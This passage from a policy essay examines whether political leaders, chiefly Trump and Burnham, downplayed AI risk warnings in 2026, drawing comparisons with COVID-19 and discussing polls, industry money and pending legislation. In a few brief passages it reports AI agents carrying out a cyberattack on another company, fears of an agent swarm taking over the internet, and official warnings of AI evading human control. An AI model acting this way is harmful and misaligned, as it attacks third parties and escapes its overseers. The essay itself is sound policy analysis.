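*p* > *F* / [*F* + *q* × (*D* − *E*)].

With *F* at 4, *E* at 3 and *D* at 100, a leader whose action was sure to work would act at any risk above 4%. If a rival would probably go ahead regardless, leaving the action with a 10% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 29%. At a 1% chance, it would be 80%. Even leaders who fear for their own lives may do nothing if acting alone seems pointless. An agreement between the main rivals would raise *q*, as would control over the supply of advanced chips. The commenter Mau pointed out that chip production depends on a few countries, so those governments could influence AI everywhere, at least for a while.

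Personal danger also changes a leader's behaviour only if the leader believes the danger is real. Johnson and Zingaretti were in danger themselves in 2020, and both caught the virus, but neither had taken the threat seriously.

Leaders who take a technology seriously also don't always restrain it. Jacob Cannell, in another comment on Soares's post, recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard realised early that nuclear weapons were possible. Governments listened once Szilard had recruited Albert Einstein, and then raced to build the bomb. A leader who became convinced that AI could decide a war might likewise race to build it.

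### Fear of alarming the public

Trump's and Johnson's excuse, that they did not want to alarm people, should be weaker for AI. A warning about a virus can cause panic buying, but people would have nothing obvious to stockpile after a warning about AI. They might sell shares, worry about their jobs or demand a ban. A leader might dislike these reactions, but they are ordinary political and economic ones and hardly justify hiding a danger.

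Officials may still worry about panic. Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare explanations of an AI crisis that win public support without causing panic or spreading false information. They also note that developers have good security reasons not to disclose a weakness that others could exploit. A government that learned of such a weakness could justify keeping the details secret for a while, whereas it could not have justified hiding the number of people in hospital with COVID-19. But it could still say that a danger exists, so keeping the details secret would not require it to reassure the public.

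Reassurances about AI may be more effective than those about COVID-19 because fewer people can check them. In 2020, the spread of the virus proved optimistic leaders wrong within weeks. The public has no similar way to check a claim that AI is under control, and Wilkinson and colleagues report that companies own most of the technical evidence. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* also raises the concern that a degraded information environment has made societies less able to take in warnings. People who distrust both the government and the experts may ignore true warnings as well as false reassurances.

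### When leaders would be right to discount a warning

All of this assumes that the warnings are sound, but many will not be. Researchers may misread a test, or a journalist may report a minor fault as a near-disaster. Halting AI development after every report would do a great deal of harm, since AI may speed up medicine and science. If only one warning in 50 is real and each precaution does 5 units of harm, a leader who acts on all 50 warnings does 250 units of harm to prevent 100.

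There are respectable arguments that the risk is small. In a 2020 debate summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon and that researchers would not be foolish enough to build a machine that pursued a single goal at any cost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that giving a machine several goals does not solve the problem, because designers will always leave something out. A leader who found Pinker more convincing and said so would not be downplaying the danger, unless their own advisers had told them otherwise.

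Sceptical forecasts can also be wrong. In 2020, Pinker and Russell doubted that developers could reach general intelligence just by making existing models larger, partly because those models could barely reason or learn from a few examples. Later models could do both. The pace of AI progress would have surprised a leader who relied on those doubts, as the speed of the epidemic surprised ministers.

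As with Johnson and swine flu, a series of false alarms does not justify ignoring the next warning. The right response depends on how much of a burden the precaution would be. If there is a 2% chance of losing $100, it makes sense to spend $1 to prevent the loss, but not $5. For AI, the precautions that impose little burden include outside testing, incident reporting and a plan for shutting down a dangerous system. Most of these would be useful even if the warning turned out to be wrong.

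### When the people giving warnings could gain

AI companies are among those warning about AI, and some regulation would help them. Suppose complying with a safety law costs any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company might welcome the law because it would drive out smaller competitors. Wilkinson and colleagues note that some supporters of AI regulation want to protect national industries, or even to speed up development.

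An AI company's warning can also advertise its product. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes the developer Anthropic after hackers used its model Claude for cyberattacks. The company argued that the abilities behind the attacks also made Claude crucial for defending against them. That may well be true, but Anthropic sells Claude and so benefits from the claim. Companies also have a reason to play down danger, since admitting that a system is dangerous could delay its release and frighten investors. A leader therefore can't assume that a developer is exaggerating.

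A company's warning is more convincing if academics and government testers, who have different interests, agree with it, or if the company supports rules that would hurt it more than its competitors. Leaders can also accept a company's evidence while rejecting the law it proposes. If its tests show that its model can help make a biological weapon, that result can still be accurate even if the company wants to write the regulations.

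Peter Navarro's memos of early 2020 show the risk of judging a warning by its author. Officials had reason to suspect his motives, but his second memo warned of 1 to 2 million American deaths, and more than a million Americans eventually died.

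## How have political leaders responded to AI warnings so far?

By September 2026, some of the loudest warnings about AI came from the people building it. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay asking for slower AI development. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and asked the American government to help coordinate internationally. Elon Musk also called for more oversight.

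Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that month that AI had a greater than 10% chance of threatening humanity's survival within ten years (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

Governments had also heard warnings from their own officials. In a House of Lords exchange from January 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a member quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, on AI systems that might evade human control. The member also quoted the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, on a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The minister answered that existing regulators, informed by the institute's findings, would deal with AI.

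### From Paris to the "hoax" posts

The Trump administration had chosen its policy long before these warnings. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said governments should question whether safety rules requested by a large company would mainly benefit that company. Vance acknowledged that safety still mattered. His speech set priorities and did not claim that the danger was small, so it is hard to call it downplaying.

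Trump dismissed warnings about AI in September 2026. On the 13th, he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, but did not rule out some guardrails (Duster (2026), *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", that opposition to AI and data centres was a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, he mocked the idea of robots marching into cities (RTL Today (2026), *'I am the hoax buster'*).

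Whether this was downplaying depends on what Trump had been told, and some of the people he listened to were sceptics. According to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, thought the fears were overblown. Trump called Huang during a live interview that Monday, and the two agreed in front of the audience.

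But Trump had other information too. He boasted the same day that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. A government that bans a model must think some AI could do serious harm, though not necessarily that it could end humanity. "Hoax" is also a stronger claim than "unlikely", because it implies the people giving the warning know it is false. So the posts probably downplayed the danger. The evidence is weaker than the Woodward tapes, because no private remark from those weeks shows Trump taking the danger more seriously than he did in public.

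Trump reasonably asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. They may be doing so because they believe their own warnings. Sacks gave a different explanation in November, after Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The same rules could hardly both bankrupt Anthropic and enrich it, but Trump and Sacks were responding to different proposals. Each found a reason to dismiss the warning without discussing whether it was correct.

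### Trump's softer language in the autumn

Later in September Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". On the 29th he announced that he and the heads of AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). On 4 October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026)). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

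In a CBS interview reported six days after the midterm elections of 3 November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he opposed any rules that might drop the United States to "a deep second position", and claimed that China had none (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He was wrong about China. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, although those rules are largely about political content. On 19 November, Trump again opposed strong rules, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In Bloomberg's account of the same remarks, he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

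| Date | Speaker | On growth or China | On the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance | Too much regulation could kill the industry | It matters, but opportunity comes first |
| 13 September 2026 | Trump | Whoever wins with AI wins | The predictions won't come true |
| 14 September | Trump | Only China is happy about the campaign against AI | It is a hoax |
| Early November | Trump | Rules must not put the country far behind China | It is manageable |
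| 19 November | Trump | Robust regulation would "stifle" the industry | AI has "bad elements" |

The middle column hardly changes. In the last column, Trump's account of the danger goes from "hoax" to "manageable" in eight weeks, yet he still concluded that the government should not regulate much. If his view of the danger had determined his policy, such a large shift should have changed the policy too. He seems instead to have started with the economy and China and adjusted his account of the danger to fit.

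On a more generous reading, the heads of the largest AI companies may have persuaded Trump that the risk was real when they met him in the week before he announced the task force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). He had also mentioned guardrails on 13 September, so the "hoax" posts may have been an outburst rather than his settled view.

### Burnham repeated his advisers' warning

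Andy Burnham, who became the British prime minister in July 2026, did almost the opposite on 30 November. He read aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The letter also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

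Burnham published the letter that afternoon, so anyone could compare his words with the advice. He conveyed the scientists' uncertainty, and said he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest that all was doom. If anything, he was slightly blunter than they were when he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". In 2020, by contrast, the British public could not read SAGE's advice until the end of May.

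He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase could have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, just as early COVID-19 counts rose when doctors began testing. But one attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham's office said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Two days after the hearing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks (Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

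The attack may have influenced the timing of Burnham's warning, because it gave him an example that voters could understand. But he said he was responding to the institute's letter and to conversations with company heads, some of whom had told him that governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing.

Burnham was much less bold about legislation. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

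- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks;
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. Yet Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged him to keep that promise. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied on 20 November, ten days before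 the hearing, by emphasising the role of existing regulators.

There is a reasonable case for putting international rules first, because the most advanced developers are mainly American and Chinese, and a strict British law might only lead them to stop offering their best models in Britain. But waiting for other countries is also an easy way to put off a difficult decision. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reports that in September Britain had still not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Signing it would have been a simple way to start if international principles were the priority.

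Burnham also risked less by speaking frankly than Trump would have with the same speech. A slowdown would mostly hurt companies based elsewhere, and Burnham does not have to hold a general election until 2029. He still has some economic reasons to be cautious, because Britain attracts a lot of AI investment and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The comparison suggests that economic interests affect how leaders talk about AI, but Burnham and Trump also differ in party, temperament and advisers.

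### Talks between the United States and China

The argument that rules would help China is much weaker if China accepts the same rules, so Trump's behaviour towards China is a useful test of whether he believes it. If he is worried only about losing the race, he should welcome a joint agreement that he could verify. He would have no reason to want one if he thought the danger was invented.

The evidence so far slightly favours the first description. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Bessent said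 the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, but Voice of America pointed out that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

The United States and China were also still competing. Days before Trump's remarks of 19 November, the American government had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. The measure could slow dangerous AI in China, but the government would have wanted it for commercial and military reasons even without concerns about losing control of AI.

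### What the AI boom is worth to a president

AI now contributes much of the growth that makes the American economy look healthy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. A small sector can account for most growth when the rest of the economy barely grows. For example, in an economy of 100, a sector of 4 that grows by 25% adds 1. If the other 96 grows by 0.1%, it adds only about 0.1.

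Furman's figure exaggerates what the country would lose from a slowdown. It includes equipment and software that have little to do with AI, and he noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries. But a president who saw the figure could easily conclude that a pause in AI would bring a recession.

Share prices depend on AI even more. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Basu lists the booming stock market among the reasons AI appeals to Trump, along with the race against China and the construction of data centres and power plants. He also thinks Trump now sees the boom as his own achievement, and the safety campaign as an attempt to take it from him.

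On the morning of the "hoax" posts, shares slipped because investors thought companies might build data centres more slowly. The fall can't explain Trump's opposition to a slowdown, because he had already rejected the idea while in Ireland on the Sunday, when the market was closed. At most, it could have made him angrier. The episode still resembles February 2020, when he was most reassuring about COVID-19 as the market fell. It also shows that investors react when powerful people call for restraint, so a president who endorsed Amodei's warning could expect a larger fall.

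Campaign money gives members of Congress a more direct reason to listen to the industry. Leading the Future, a campaign group, reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light, national rules on AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want more safeguards.

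Those sums differ by a factor of six, but they are early figures for the midterms, and Public First Action also sought money from other donors. The industry is divided, so a candidate who supports regulation can now find wealthy backers. OpenAI's position is hard to describe as simply for or against rules, since its president was funding one side while its chief executive was asking the government for help.

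### Voters want AI to slow down

American voters in 2026 were already worried about AI, whereas few voters in February 2020 were asking for COVID-19 restrictions. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on 8 October, found that 64% thought so, including majorities of both parties' supporters, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so most of the electorate worried about a danger that Trump was dismissing as a hoax.

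People may say this only because the question does not mention any downside. But when Gallup mentioned one in 2025, 80% of Americans still wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development. Data security is popular in itself, though, so some of the 80% may not have been thinking about catastrophes.

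Opinions like these matter to politicians only if they change votes, and there is little evidence that fear of a catastrophe does. Electricity bills, which people are already paying, can change votes. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two Republicans by wide margins from the commission that regulates the state's power companies, after a campaign about rising bills in which Democrats criticised the demands of data centres. Voters who are mildly worried about extinction but furious about their power bills give politicians more reason to restrict data centres than to test models for dangerous abilities.

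Trump's team saw AI as an electoral issue. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the backlash was a "psyop" linked to the election season, and ABC News described AI as a political liability. If Trump had expected to win votes by calling the danger a hoax, he would probably have kept doing so until November. Instead, he announced the self-policing accord five weeks before the midterms and the task force 30 days before. Both were visible and required little sacrifice, as we would expect if he wanted worried voters to see him act but didn't want to slow the AI boom. After the vote, he went back to warning against robust regulation, though he also said he would accept guardrails.

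An approaching election seems, if anything, to have pushed Trump towards taking AI more seriously. But this reading relies on a few dates, and company heads were pressing him for action in the same weeks. He also can't run for president again, so only his party's seats were at risk.

Burnham may have felt similar pressure even without an election. The Straits Times reported that he told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office.

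### Most responses do not bind anyone

A leader can satisfy worried voters with a speech, so what matters more is whether anyone now has to behave differently.

| Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| American "self-police" accord | The companies, if they choose to keep their word |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody outside the government |
| "Joint guardrails" with China | Nobody, because there is no published text |
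| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet, and perhaps nobody after 2027 |
| British cyber security bill | Essential services and data centres, once it passes |
| Temporary ban on an Anthropic model | One company, for a limited time |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers, since January 2026 |

The harshest of these measures, the ban on Anthropic's model, came from the administration that most dislikes regulation. It shows that the American government can already stop a company when it wants to. But Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration, and the Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk. When officials use such a power against one company at their own discretion, other developers have little idea what they have to do, and a president can ignore the same risk in a company he likes.

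A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not let officials block a dangerous model. The European Union's AI Act goes a little further. Since August 2025, it has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

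British ministers depend on the companies' goodwill, because the AI Security Institute can test a new model before release only if the developer provides it. AJ Bell cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. At the November hearing, Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic asks governments for more oversight, so these cases suggest that even sympathetic developers will not always volunteer what a regulator needs.

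After the Hugging Face attack, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ministers asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The plans Burnham announced on 30 November are mostly voluntary too. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models. He also promised another £500 million, partly for testing AI and partly for defences against cyberattacks, which commits the government but not the developers. The cyber security bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It addresses the risk that criminals will use AI as a weapon, but does little about the risk that a developer will lose control of its own system.

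Congress has not passed anything either. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed requiring large developers to disclose "catastrophic" risks and barring states from regulating AI model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). On the day of the "hoax" posts, House Democrats were circulating a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*).

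By early December there were three major AI proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others.

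Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it and Trump signed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Amodei's 6-to-12-month forecast ends in September 2027, two months before the G20 leaders meet in Manchester, though he may well be wrong about the date. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the summit, but he did not say what Britain would require of anyone before then.
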